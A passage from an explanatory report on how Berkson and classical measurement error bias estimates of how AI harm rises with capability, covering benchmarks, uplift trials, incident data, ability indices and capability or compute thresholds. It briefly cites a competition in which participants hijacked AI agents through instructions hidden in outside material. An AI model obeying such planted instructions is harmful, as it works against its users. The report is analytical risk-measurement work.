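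Logistic regression is a more common model for yes-or-no outcomes, and its S-curve is very similar to Φ. No exact formula exists for its bias, but *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) uses this similarity to approximate the bias from classical error. The approximation in effect multiplies the term added to 1 under the square root by about 0.35. In the example above, a logistic slope of 2 would fall to about 1.42 with classical error and, by the same adjustment, to about 1.72 with Berkson error.

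This similarity does not hold for rare harms. When the probability is low, the logistic curve is nearly exponential, so constant Berkson error raises the level and barely affects the slope, while classical error multiplies the slope by λ. *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures* gives division by λ as a correction for a logistic coefficient when the disease is rare and exposure is normally distributed, or when the error is small. The experts' estimates for the malware step, from 25% to 65%, are in the middle of the curve, where blurring reduces the slope. A one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe is in the tail, where the choice between Φ and a logistic curve matters, although the two would be hard to distinguish with ordinary data.

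Oraby and colleagues tested whether a model can correct for Berkson error when the outcome is yes or no. They used the job histories of 813 Canadians from a study of brain cancer and electromagnetic fields at work. For each job, they drew individual exposures from a gamma distribution with the mean and SD listed for that job in a table. They simulated cancers for true slopes from 0 to 0.4, with 100 sets of exposures and 100 sets of outcomes for each slope. In ordinary logistic regression, a method that averaged the risk over the spread of exposures within each job had negligible bias and did better than using any single average exposure. In conditional logistic regression, which compares each patient only with similar people who do not have the disease, none of the methods gave accurate slopes.

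These results may not apply to AI harm. The correction formula requires an intercept of zero or more, which means at least a 50% chance of the outcome at zero exposure, and the simulation used an intercept equivalent to 73%. Most harms are far less likely than that, so an analyst would need to do the averaging numerically. Oraby and colleagues also derived a correction for Poisson regression but didn't simulate it, because they expected much the same results as for logistic regression. That is doubtful, because scatter can raise an expected count without limit, while a probability can't exceed 1.

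### Harm with a threshold

Some harms may be impossible until a system reaches a certain capability, c. For example, a system that can complete only nine of the ten steps in making a weapon might provide no useful help. This threshold for harm may differ from the thresholds developers use to classify systems.

Under Berkson error, the chance that a system at assigned level W is really above c is

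Φ((W − c) / SD(V)).

The sudden step becomes an S-curve. Suppose the threshold c is 70 and true levels scatter around the assigned level with an SD of 5. A system with an assigned level of 65, one SD below the threshold, has a 16% chance of truly being above the threshold. The chance is 50% at an assigned level of 70 and 84% at 75.

Classical error gives different probabilities for the same numbers. If capabilities average 50 with an SD of 10, and the test error has an SD of 5, a system that scores 65 has only a 4% chance of being above the threshold of 70. The chance is 19% at a score of 70 and reaches 50% only at 75. High scores in this population are partly luck, so a system that scores exactly 70 is probably below the threshold, whereas under Berkson error a system assigned a value of 70 is equally likely to be above or below it.

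Blurring also makes it hard to tell from harm data how sharp a threshold is. Under Berkson error, the fitted slope of an S-curve can't exceed 1/SD(V), however steep the true curve is. If SD(V) is 0.5, a true slope of 10 gives a fitted slope of 1.96, and a perfect step gives 2. It would take an enormous dataset to tell whether danger jumps at one capability level or rises over a short range.

Harm might instead be zero up to the threshold and then rise in a straight line, a shape that air pollution researchers call a hockey stick. With Berkson error, systems assigned exactly to the threshold cause some harm on average, because half of them are above it. Their average harm equals that of a system whose true capability is 0.4 error SDs past the threshold, or 2 points if the error SD is 5. Average harm is also above zero at assigned levels somewhat below the threshold, so the curve bends gradually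 instead of having a sharp corner.

Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022), of the economic consultancy NERA, studied thresholds under classical error in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds*. They simulated the deaths of two million 60-year-old men in 100 cities over 20 years, where fine-particle pollution raised mortality only above a threshold. They combined three thresholds, five strengths of effect and three amounts of error, and repeated each combination with 100 sets of mismeasured pollution levels. As the error grew, statistical tests found the threshold less often, and the estimates of the threshold and of pollution's effect became too low. A real study gets only one fitted curve, and many of the individual curves in the simulation had no visible threshold. Some bent the opposite way over part of the range.

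If the threshold applies to each person's own exposure, differences in exposure between people in the same city would also smooth out the corner in the curve. A dataset with pure Berkson error could therefore fail to show a real threshold too. Glasgow and colleagues left out Berkson error on the grounds that it does not bias the curve, which would be right for a straight line but not for a curve with this kind of threshold.

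### Recovering the shape of the curve

Analysts often don't know whether harm is exponential, S-shaped or has a threshold. Classical error makes it difficult to find out by fitting a flexible curve, because it generally makes curved relationships look straighter. In *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) tested how well statistical corrections can recover the true shape. They simulated 1,500 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome and five shapes: a J-shaped curve, a straight line, two kinds of threshold and a curve that levels off. The error variance was either half the variance of the true exposure or equal to it, giving reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.5. The teams that programmed most of the corrections did not know the true shapes.

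Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) was the most accurate method overall. It adds increasing amounts of error to the data, records how the fitted curve changes, and extrapolates back to the curve expected with no error. Regression calibration, which replaces each noisy measurement with the expected true value, was much less consistent. When both methods used the same type of flexible curve, their mean squared errors for the straight line were nearly equal, at 0.0014 for regression calibration and 0.0012 for SIMEX. For the threshold above the median exposure, they were 0.0265 and 0.0051, and for the J-shaped curve, they were 0.0857 and 0.0059.

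The researchers had expected SIMEX to do worst and are still investigating why it did not. This may partly be because the expected values used in regression calibration still have Berkson error, which blurs a curve. The two shapes on which regression calibration did worst were also the only two with skewed distributions of true exposure, which could have made the expected values inaccurate. The simulations do not separate these explanations.

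Correcting for measurement error can also make estimates worse. Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*, report the project's pilot round, which used one dataset of 15,000 people for each shape. For the threshold above the median, ignoring the measurement error gave a mean squared error of 0.0023, while the best correction gave 0.0033. Corrections reduce bias but make estimates more variable, and chance also affects results from a single dataset. For the curve that levels off, SIMEX reduced the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.010.

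Both papers measured accuracy over the central 95% of true exposures. A model of AI harm is often needed most at the top of the capability range or beyond it, where data are sparser and the exponential and threshold examples above have their largest absolute errors. Good average accuracy in these simulations is therefore weak evidence that a correction would recover that part of the curve.

### Biases by harm function

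In the table, "level" compares the fitted curve with the true curve at the same number of points. The classical columns also assume that true capability is normally distributed.

| Harm function | Slope with Berkson error | Level with Berkson error | Slope with classical error | Level with classical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, α + βX | β | Correct | λβ | Too high below the average score, too low above it |
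| Exponential, exp(α + βX) | β | Multiplied by exp(β² var(V) / 2) | λβ | Too high until β var(X) / 2 above the average score, too low beyond |
| Exponential, with var(V) = κW | β + β²κ / 2 | Multiplied by exp(β²κW / 2) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Probability, Φ(α + βX) | β / √(1 + β² var(V)) | Closer to 50%; the 50% point stays in place | λβ / √(1 + β² var(X)(1 − λ)) | The 50% point is 1/λ times as far from the average score |
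| Step at capability c | S-curve with slope 1 / SD(V) | Too high below c, too low above it | S-curve with slope √λ / SD(U) | The 50% point is 1/λ times as far from the average score as c is |

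## Which error arises in regressions, trials and incident data

An analyst can estimate a harm slope from data in at least four ways. The kind of error each one produces depends on whether the true capability or the recorded level came first.

| Design | Recorded level | What came first | Error | Effect on a straight-line harm slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm measures compared with benchmark scores across AI systems | Each system's score | The system's true capability | Mainly classical | Usually too flat |
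| Randomised trial of access to AI | The group each person joins | The assignment | Like Berkson error, but the average help can be lower than assumed | Too flat if people get little help from the AI |
| Incident counts matched to the best AI system of each period | The best system's score | The period's score, which stands in for whatever attackers used | One-sided | Too flat if attackers fall further behind, too steep if they catch up |
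| Harm compared with an ability index built from many benchmarks | The estimated ability | The system's true capability | Classical or Berkson, depending on how the analyst calculates the estimate | Too flat or correct |

### Harm measures and benchmark scores

Suppose an analyst collects benchmark scores for a few dozen AI systems, measures a harm for each, such as the share of attacks on the system that succeed, and fits a line. Each system had its capability before anyone tested it, so the error in the scores is mainly classical. Most evaluations tacitly rely on classical test theory, which uses the equation W = X + U with different symbols. According to *Position*, evaluators assume this theory whenever they report a system's average result over a set of questions and treat every question as equally informative.

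Some of the error in a benchmark score comes from the limited number of tasks. If a system would pass a proportion p of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on n of them has an SD of √(p(1 − p)/n) around p. For a system that passes half the tasks on a 40-task benchmark, the SD is about 8 percentage points. If true scores have an SD of 20 points across systems, the reliability ratio λ is 400 / (400 + 62.5), or about 0.86, and the estimated harm slope is 14% too low. With 400 tasks, the SD would be 2.5 points and the slope would be less than 2% too low.

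The real attenuation from this source is probably a little milder, because scores near 0% or 100% have smaller errors than scores near 50%. The systems also usually take the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores and moves the fitted line sideways without changing its slope much.

Other errors can be much larger. *Position* adds terms to the equation for the wording of the questions, the system's settings and the surrounding context, which can all systematically shift an AI system's score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one AI model passed between 20% and 80% of the tasks on a benchmark, depending on the software around it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites tests of customer-service agents in which success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which AI program played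 the customer. If such differences are random across systems, they add to the classical error. An extra error with an SD of 15 points would reduce λ in the example from 0.86 to 0.58.

But the differences may not be random. If developers build the best software around their strongest systems, and attackers don't have that software, the scores of the strongest systems will be the most inflated. This spreads the scores out and flattens the slope further. A flawed benchmark can have the opposite effect. Caban describes one on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. If every system passes those tasks and the others measure capability accurately, the recorded score is 38 + 0.62X. The scores are then too close together, and the fitted slope is 1.6 times the true one.

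Errors in the harm measure matter too, especially when a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. Random noise added to a harm figure doesn't bias a straight-line slope, but random mistakes in yes-or-no labels do. Suppose a judge wrongly counts a share a of failed attacks as successes and misses a share b of real successes. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is

a + (1 − a − b)p,

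so the slope shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b. Error rates of 10% each way would reduce it by a fifth. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the true effect of a treatment on a yes-or-no outcome was 1.0, and random labelling errors reduced the estimate to 0.62. A second labeller made fewer mistakes overall but tended to miss harms in the treated group, which reduced the estimate to 0.37.

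Errors that depend on which system is being tested can distort results more than frequent random errors. Riegler and colleagues found that an AI judge often counted one system's refusals as successful attacks because the refusals followed the requested format. If more capable systems write more elaborate refusals, such a judge could make harm appear to rise with capability when it does not.

### A real comparison across 15 systems

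*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) compared capability and harm scores for 15 AI systems. The benchmark contains 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice, such as a stateless person who would risk arrest by going to the police. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities. "Capability" here means whether the person could act on the advice, which is much narrower than a system's general ability. A higher harm score means safer advice.

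The two scores rise together among the weaker systems, but safety rises less with capability among the stronger ones. The four weakest systems average 1.7 for capability and 2.0 for safety, while the other eleven average 3.2 and 2.8. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 points lower for safety. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest capability score, 4.17, but its safety score of 3.08 is almost the same as that of Kimi K2.6, whose capability score is only 3.11. A straight line through the published averages rises by 0.47 points of safety per point of capability for all 15 systems, and by 0.23 for the eleven strongest.

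Random variation between messages is too small to explain the difference, although classical error does flatten a slope more when the systems are closer together. Even if individual scores varied as much as a scale from 1 to 5 allows, an average over 400 messages would have a standard error of only 0.1 points, and λ among the eleven strongest systems would still be about 0.96.

A more serious concern is that both scores come from the same replies and the same judge. If U is the error in the capability score and E is the error in the safety score, the fitted slope approaches

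(β var(X) + cov(U, E)) / var(W).

A judge that favors a system's writing style may score it too high on both qualities. The errors in the two scores then have a positive covariance, which can make the slope too steep, and scoring more messages won't correct this. The judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was also one of the 15 systems.

Iranmanesh and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators from the regions in question and found good agreement. A second AI judge gave similar results on a subset of replies. The judge scored safety against a full description of the person's circumstances, but scored capability on constraints it could identify in the message. These precautions make a large error shared by both scores less likely, but they don't show whether the judge favoured particular systems. The weaker link among strong systems may well be real, since favouring some systems on both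 scores would tend to hide it.

Even if every score were exact, such a slope could mislead when fitted across developers, because it might mix the effect of capability with differences in safety training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which participants made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models with instructions hidden in outside material. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

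### Trials that give people access to AI

The error in a randomised trial resembles Berkson error. Researchers set the recorded level first, by assigning each person to a group with or without AI, and the help that people actually get varies within each group.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure that stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

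Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After combining the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

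Suppose an analyst codes access to AI as W = 1 and no access as W = 0, and reads 1 as the help that a person would get by using the systems fully and well. Let m₁ be the average help that people with access actually get, and m₀ the average in the other group. If the outcome is linear in help, the difference between the groups is

β(m₁ − m₀).

Variation in help around m₁ and m₀ makes this difference less precise but does not bias it. Bias comes from the averages. If people with access get 60% of the possible help on average and the others get 5%, the expected difference is only 55% of β. The deviation V = X − W then averages −0.4 in the first group and +0.05 in the second, which violates the condition that Berkson error average zero at every assigned level. The slope is too flat, as it would be with classical error, but reducing the variation in help would not make it steeper unless average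 help among people with access also rose.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, m₀ was probably close to zero. Only four people in the group without AI reported using it, in at most a quarter of their sessions, or at most about 1.3% of the group's sessions. In the group with AI, usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), and 40% of its members never uploaded an image. m₁ is unknown because nobody knows what full use would have looked like.

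If the harm model is meant to predict what happens when untrained people get access to AI, the difference between the groups is the right estimate, because low uptake is part of that effect. The same estimate is probably too low for a model of how much the systems could help someone who used them well.

Comparing heavy and light users to avoid this problem would change the type of error. Token use is a noisy measure of how much the AI helped, since a short conversation can be more useful than a long one. Its error is therefore closer to classical and would tend to flatten the slope. People also choose how much to use AI, and those who are struggling may ask for more help. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). They take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the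 amount of AI use and success, but the interval is wide, and noise in token use could hide a real relationship.

Assignment can also affect results in other ways. People with AI made fewer internet searches, so the trial estimates the benefit of AI minus any benefit they lost by searching less. Differences in AI training are less likely to be a problem because both groups took the same four-hour course before random assignment.

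One trial of this kind compares access with no access, which isn't enough to show how harm rises with capability. An analyst could combine several trials and give each one a benchmark score for the AI systems it used. That score is uncertain, and everyone with access in a trial shares the same error, so adding participants doesn't reduce it. Across trials, this error acts like classical error. Choosing the right score can also be difficult when the available systems change during a trial. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result reflects a changing mixture of systems.

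### Incident counts and the best available system

Incident records often don't identify the AI system an attacker used. An analyst relating quarterly incident counts to capability might therefore use the score of the frontier system, meaning the best one available in each quarter.

When one air-quality monitor stands for a whole city, residents can breathe air that is cleaner or dirtier than its reading. When a frontier score stands for the AI capability attackers have, the error is mostly one-sided, because few attackers have anything better than the frontier and many use older or cheaper systems. Butland and colleagues cite simulations of air pollution in which putting more monitors in highly polluted places made the estimated health effects too small. Using frontier scores is an extreme version of this, equivalent to always putting the monitor in the most polluted street.

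Let G be the gap between the frontier score and the average capability that attackers use, so that X = W − G. If harm is linear in capability and the gap is unrelated to other causes of harm, the fitted slope approaches

β(1 − g),

where g is the average increase in the gap for each extra point of frontier capability. A constant gap makes g zero. The slope is then correct, although the line gives too little harm for any system whose true capability is known. If the gap widens, the slope is too flat, and if it narrows, the slope is too steep.

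*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year on its scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, the frontier rises by 1.65 units in three years. If attackers start six months behind the frontier and end a year behind, the capability they use rises by only about 1.38 units, and the fitted slope is 0.83β. If they start a year behind and end six months behind, it rises by about 1.93 units, and the slope is 1.17β. Even a constant delay can bias the slope if progress speeds up, because a one-year delay then becomes a wider gap in capability.

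The gap can also change suddenly. Riegler and colleagues describe how Anthropic offered one frontier model only to selected partners in April 2026, and how a US export-control directive in June led the company to disable two others for all customers for about three weeks. A frontier series that included those models would show a rise in capability that most attackers could not use. The error can also go in the opposite direction, because attackers who build better software around an ordinary model may do better than one would expect from a frontier model's benchmark score.

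*Frontier Lag* (2026) measures a similar gap in academic research, between the capability of the AI systems that papers studied and that of the frontier. Someone could measure this gap for incidents too, but only where the AI system is known and has a capability score. Missing scores also limited the academic study, where a check using a different capability index could cover only 55% of 18,574 papers.

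Frontier scores also contain some classical error because they are measured, and choosing the highest score biases the frontier upward. Suppose several systems have the same true capability and their scores have errors with an SD of 5 points. The highest of three scores will be about 4 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 8 points too high. This is a realistic concern because Ho and colleagues found the ten best systems within about 0.2 units of one another, less than half a year of progress. If the number of close competitors grows over time, the recorded frontier rises faster than the true one, so the estimated harm slope is too flat.

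The largest problem is probably that frontier capability rises so steadily. Ho and colleagues found a roughly straight line over time, so the frontier score adds little information beyond the date. If the number of AI users grew or incident reporting improved over the same period, the capability slope would include those effects and probably be too steep. An analyst could remove the trend and look only at whether incidents jump when the frontier does. But the jumps are small compared with the trend, so measurement error makes up more of the remaining variation, and λ falls.

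### Ability indices

No single benchmark works for all AI systems, because old systems fail almost everything on hard benchmarks and new ones pass almost everything on easy ones. Researchers therefore estimate a common ability scale from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues model the score of system m on benchmark b as

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, C_m is the system's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. They fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks.

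An ability estimate from such a model can have either type of error, even when the test results are the same. If the estimate uses only a system's own results and is right on average, it equals true capability plus noise, so the error is classical. An analyst can instead combine that estimate with a prior, which is an assumption about how capability varies across systems. The best guess after combining them, called the posterior mean, is shrunk toward the average. If the prior matches the population of systems, the posterior mean has Berkson error, like the earlier prediction of true capability from a score.

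Some analysts use random draws from the posterior distribution, the range of capabilities that remain plausible after the test. The draws show how uncertain the estimates are, but they don't have Berkson error. Each draw is the posterior mean plus fresh noise, which flattens the slope again unless the analyst also uses the harm data to make the draws.

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which true capability has an SD of 10 points, test error has an SD of 5 points and the true slope is 0.05.

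| Figure the analyst uses | SD across systems | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Unshrunken estimate | 11.2 | 0.04 |
| Posterior mean | 8.9 | 0.05 |
| Random draw from the posterior | 10 | 0.04 |

Although the random draws have the same spread as true capability, only the posterior means, which vary too little, give the right slope. Arslan also recovered the true slope in simulations with shrunken scores.

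The error in the published index falls between classical and Berkson, so an analyst can't assume that it is purely either one. Ho and colleagues' fitting method includes a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero, but they fixed its strength in advance instead of deriving it from how much capability varies. The estimates are therefore partly shrunken. The paper's error bars show how far an estimate can move before the model fits 5% worse. They are not standard errors, so an analyst can't use them to identify the type of error.

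### When the prior does not match the systems

Posterior means give the right slope only if the prior suits the systems in the regression. If all the estimates are equally precise and the analyst shrinks them by a factor k instead of the correct λ, the slope is

βλ / k.

In the invented example, λ is 0.8. A prior that assumes an SD of 5 points instead of 10 gives k = 0.5, and the slope is 1.6 times as steep as it should be. A prior that assumes an SD of 20 points gives k = 0.94, and the slope is 15% too flat.

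A prior can be right for all systems but wrong for the ones an analyst selects. Suppose the analyst takes posterior means from the full population and keeps only the leading systems, whose true capabilities have an SD of 5 points. The correct λ for this group is 0.5, but the posterior means are based on the full population's λ of 0.8, so the estimated slope is (0.5/0.8)β, or about 0.63β.

Unequal precision adds another complication, because the precision of an estimate may be related to the outcome. This is the main concern of *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (Chen, Gu and Kwon, 2025). Its examples come from economics, where researchers estimate teacher quality from noisy test results and use the shrunken estimates to predict student outcomes. Shrinkage gives the right slope if precision is unrelated to both teacher quality and the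 outcome, but this is often unrealistic. In one simulation based on data from US neighbourhoods, the mean squared error with shrunken estimates was about 78 times that of a standard correction applied to the unshrunken ones.

The same problem is likely with AI because evaluators test prominent systems on many benchmarks and obscure ones on only a few. Suppose half the systems are well tested and have an average capability of 60, while the other half are poorly tested and have an average of 40. The prior mean is 50 for every system. The estimates for the well-tested group hardly move, but if λ is 0.5 for the poorly tested group, its average estimate rises to 45. The estimated difference between the groups is then 15 points when the true difference is 20, so harm appears to rise a third too quickly with capability between the groups. Prominent systems also have more users and so probably cause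 more incidents, which could make the slope steeper still.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the choice of estimate can matter with real AI data. Its regression has the same structure as one for harm, but the outcome is the price of AI services. Zhu estimated the capability of 782 AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, with standard errors from 0.033 to 3.337 and a median of 0.135. Under Zhu's main assumption about how capability varies, λ is about 0.94 for a model with the median standard error and 0.02 for the one with the largest.

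Zhu then related price to capability in 18 overlapping periods. The median slope was 1.00 with the original estimates, 0.82 after shrinking them towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month, and 0.56 with random draws. The theory predicts the low slope with random draws, because Zhu made the draws without using prices. The slope with the shrunken estimates is more surprising, because shrinkage should have made it steeper than 1.00 if the original estimates had purely classical error and the prior was right. Possible reasons are that precision is related to price, as Chen and colleagues warn, and that the original estimates already contained some shrinkage. Zhu does not claim to know which slope is correct.

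The choice of benchmarks mattered at least as much. Ten benchmarks link older and newer AI models on Zhu's scale, and six of them showed possible signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the distances between the models, and the slope with shrunken estimates fell from 0.82 to 0.43. A harm slope also depends on those distances, and shrinkage cannot correct them if the scale is distorted.

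## Levels defined by crossing a capability or compute threshold

Some risk models record only whether an AI system has crossed a threshold, and give every system in the same level the same expected harm. Assigning systems to levels produces Berkson error and an unbiased slope only if the number used for each level equals the average true capability of the systems in it.

### How developers and laws sort AI systems

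OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three capability tiers for each of several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Two models with different abilities can therefore share a tier.

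OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework uses the same definition for its "Critical" cyber capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, met this threshold. In September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet it. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

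Laws often sort models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can contest this classification, and the European Commission can also add models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

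Some thresholds refer to harm as well as capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of leading developers. Google's applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google has to judge the harm before it can assign this level, so any relationship an analyst found between the level and harm would partly reflect the level's definition.

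### The number that stands for a level

Suppose first that a developer classifies every system correctly. The analyst then needs a number W for each level, and an obvious choice is the average true capability of the systems in it. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Berkson and Classical Measurement Error Models* (Dellaporta and Damoulas, 2023) gives assigning a group's average to each of its members as an example of Berkson error. The members' deviations from that average sum to zero by definition.

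Suppose, for illustration, that true capability X has a standard normal distribution (an average of 0 and an SD of 1) and that the threshold is 1. About 16% of systems are above it, and their average capability is

φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 0.242 / 0.159 = 1.53,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ has its earlier meaning. The other 84% average −0.29. If the analyst codes the levels as −0.29 and 1.53, a straight-line harm slope is β.

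The strict Berkson model requires the scatter to be independent of the level. Here it is not fully independent, because the SD is 0.79 below the threshold and 0.45 above it. This difference biases the slope only if the harm function is curved. In the earlier example, where 20 points multiply damage by ten and capability has an SD of 10 points, an exponential curve through the two levels would have a slope about 8% too low, because the wider scatter in the lower level raises its average damage by a larger factor.

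Coding the upper level by its threshold of 1 does not give Berkson error, because every system correctly classified in that level is at or above 1. The deviation X − W is therefore never negative, and it averages 0.53. If the lower level keeps its code of −0.29, the codes are 1.29 apart but the true averages are 1.81 apart, so the fitted slope is 1.41β.

Threshold coding can still give the right slope if the average gap g between systems and their threshold is the same at every level. As with attackers' distance from the frontier, a constant gap changes only the intercept. If the gap varies between levels, the slope approaches

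β × (1 + cov(W, g) / var(W)).

With thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 in the same normal population, the three levels average 0.46, 1.38 and 2.37. These averages exceed their thresholds by similar amounts (0.46, 0.38 and 0.37), so the slope across the levels is 0.94β, close to β.

The bias can be larger when the top level contains systems far beyond its threshold. With invented thresholds of 40, 60 and 80 points, equal numbers of systems in each level, and average capabilities of 45, 65 and 95, the slope is 1.25β. OpenAI's top tiers have no upper limit, so the gap between their average capability and their threshold will probably widen as developers release stronger models. If it does, a slope fitted to threshold codes will become steeper even if the relationship between capability and harm stays the same.

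### When a noisy test decides which systems have crossed

Developers can't observe true capability either. OpenAI describes its routine evaluations as measuring proxies that approximate whether a model has reached a new tier. Suppose the developer in the normal example uses a test with a reliability λ of 0.8 and puts every system that scores above 1 into the upper level. The average true capability of the selected systems is

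√λ × φ(√λ) / (1 − Φ(√λ)) = 1.29,

compared with 1.53 under perfect classification. Of 1,000 systems, 159 are truly above the threshold and 186 score above it. About a third of the high scorers are really below the threshold, and the test misses 35 of the truly capable systems, or 22% of them.

A noisy test therefore brings classical error into a level that looks assigned. The effect on a straight-line slope depends on the analyst's codes.

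| Number that stands for each level | Lower level | Upper level | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true capability if the test were perfect | −0.29 | 1.53 | 0.87β |
| Average score of the systems in the level | −0.37 | 1.61 | 0.80β |
| Average true capability of the systems in the level | −0.29 | 1.29 | β |

Coding the levels by their average scores attenuates the slope to λβ, as using the individual scores does. Grouping the systems doesn't average out the test error, because that error partly determined which group each system joined. The analyst needs an estimate of λ to use the codes in the last row.

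OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, which makes the upper level broader still. In the illustration, a developer might follow this rule by lowering the passing score from 1 to 0.5. The test would then miss only 5% of the systems that are truly above the threshold, but more than half of the systems in the upper level would be below it. The average capability in that level would be 0.99, so coding the level by its threshold of 1 would be almost right, but only by coincidence.

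This caution makes sense for safety, since missing a dangerous model is likely to do more harm than guarding a harmless one too closely. But a risk model should not treat "could not rule out" and "meets the threshold" as the same level. Astra moved from the first description to the second in less than four weeks because OpenAI had gathered more evidence. Models that fit the first description are probably less capable on average than models that fit the second.

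Test scores can also be consistently too low. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting or software could later improve the model's performance. If that is right, the test error doesn't average to zero, and the systems in each level are more capable than the calculation above suggests.

Some classifications depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It wrote in the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that crossing this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In April 2026 it clarified that its AI research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers'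 productivity, and in May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A harm estimate based on one version of a threshold may not fit systems that the developer classified under another.

Even if every model is classified correctly, stronger safeguards at high levels can flatten the slope relating capability level to harm. These safeguards can be introduced quickly. For example, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, it introduced stricter security controls and monitoring, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

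### Training compute as an assigned level

A developer chooses how much compute to use before anyone knows how capable the model will be. This makes compute resemble Berkson's assigned levels more closely than a test score does. A simple model is

X = a + b log₁₀C + V,

where C is training compute, b is the gain in capability from ten times as much compute, a depends on the quality of the algorithms and data, and V is the remaining variation between models. If the analyst sets W = a + b log₁₀C and V averages zero at every amount of compute, the error is Berkson error. Anyone outside the company may have to estimate C from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. Mistakes in that estimate add classical error.

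The EU's legal category is a much coarser measure than compute itself, since it includes both a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations and one trained with a hundred times as many. An analyst who knows the compute should use its logarithm instead. Membership also depends on more than compute, because developers can contest the default classification. If the developers of weaker models succeed, the remaining models will be more capable on average than their compute would predict.

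Better algorithms also raise a over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that they add 5 points of capability a year. A model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, the unchanged legal threshold, will then be on average 10 points more capable than one trained with the same amount two years earlier. At the earlier harm slope of 0.05, its typical damage will be about three times as high.

Algorithmic progress can also bias the harm slope. If the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, frontier capability rises by 20 points in that time, 10 from compute and 10 from algorithms. Regressing log damage on log compute without including the date then gives a slope of 1.0, although the effect of compute alone is 0.5. The steeper slope is useful for forecasting as long as both trends continue. It would be badly wrong for predicting the effect of a cap on compute, because algorithms could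 keep improving under the cap. Adding the date to the regression can separate the two effects in principle, but steady growth in compute would make this difficult, as it does with frontier scores.

### Forecasts for AI that matches expert virologists

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how a capability threshold can come to have a single harm estimate. The study surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

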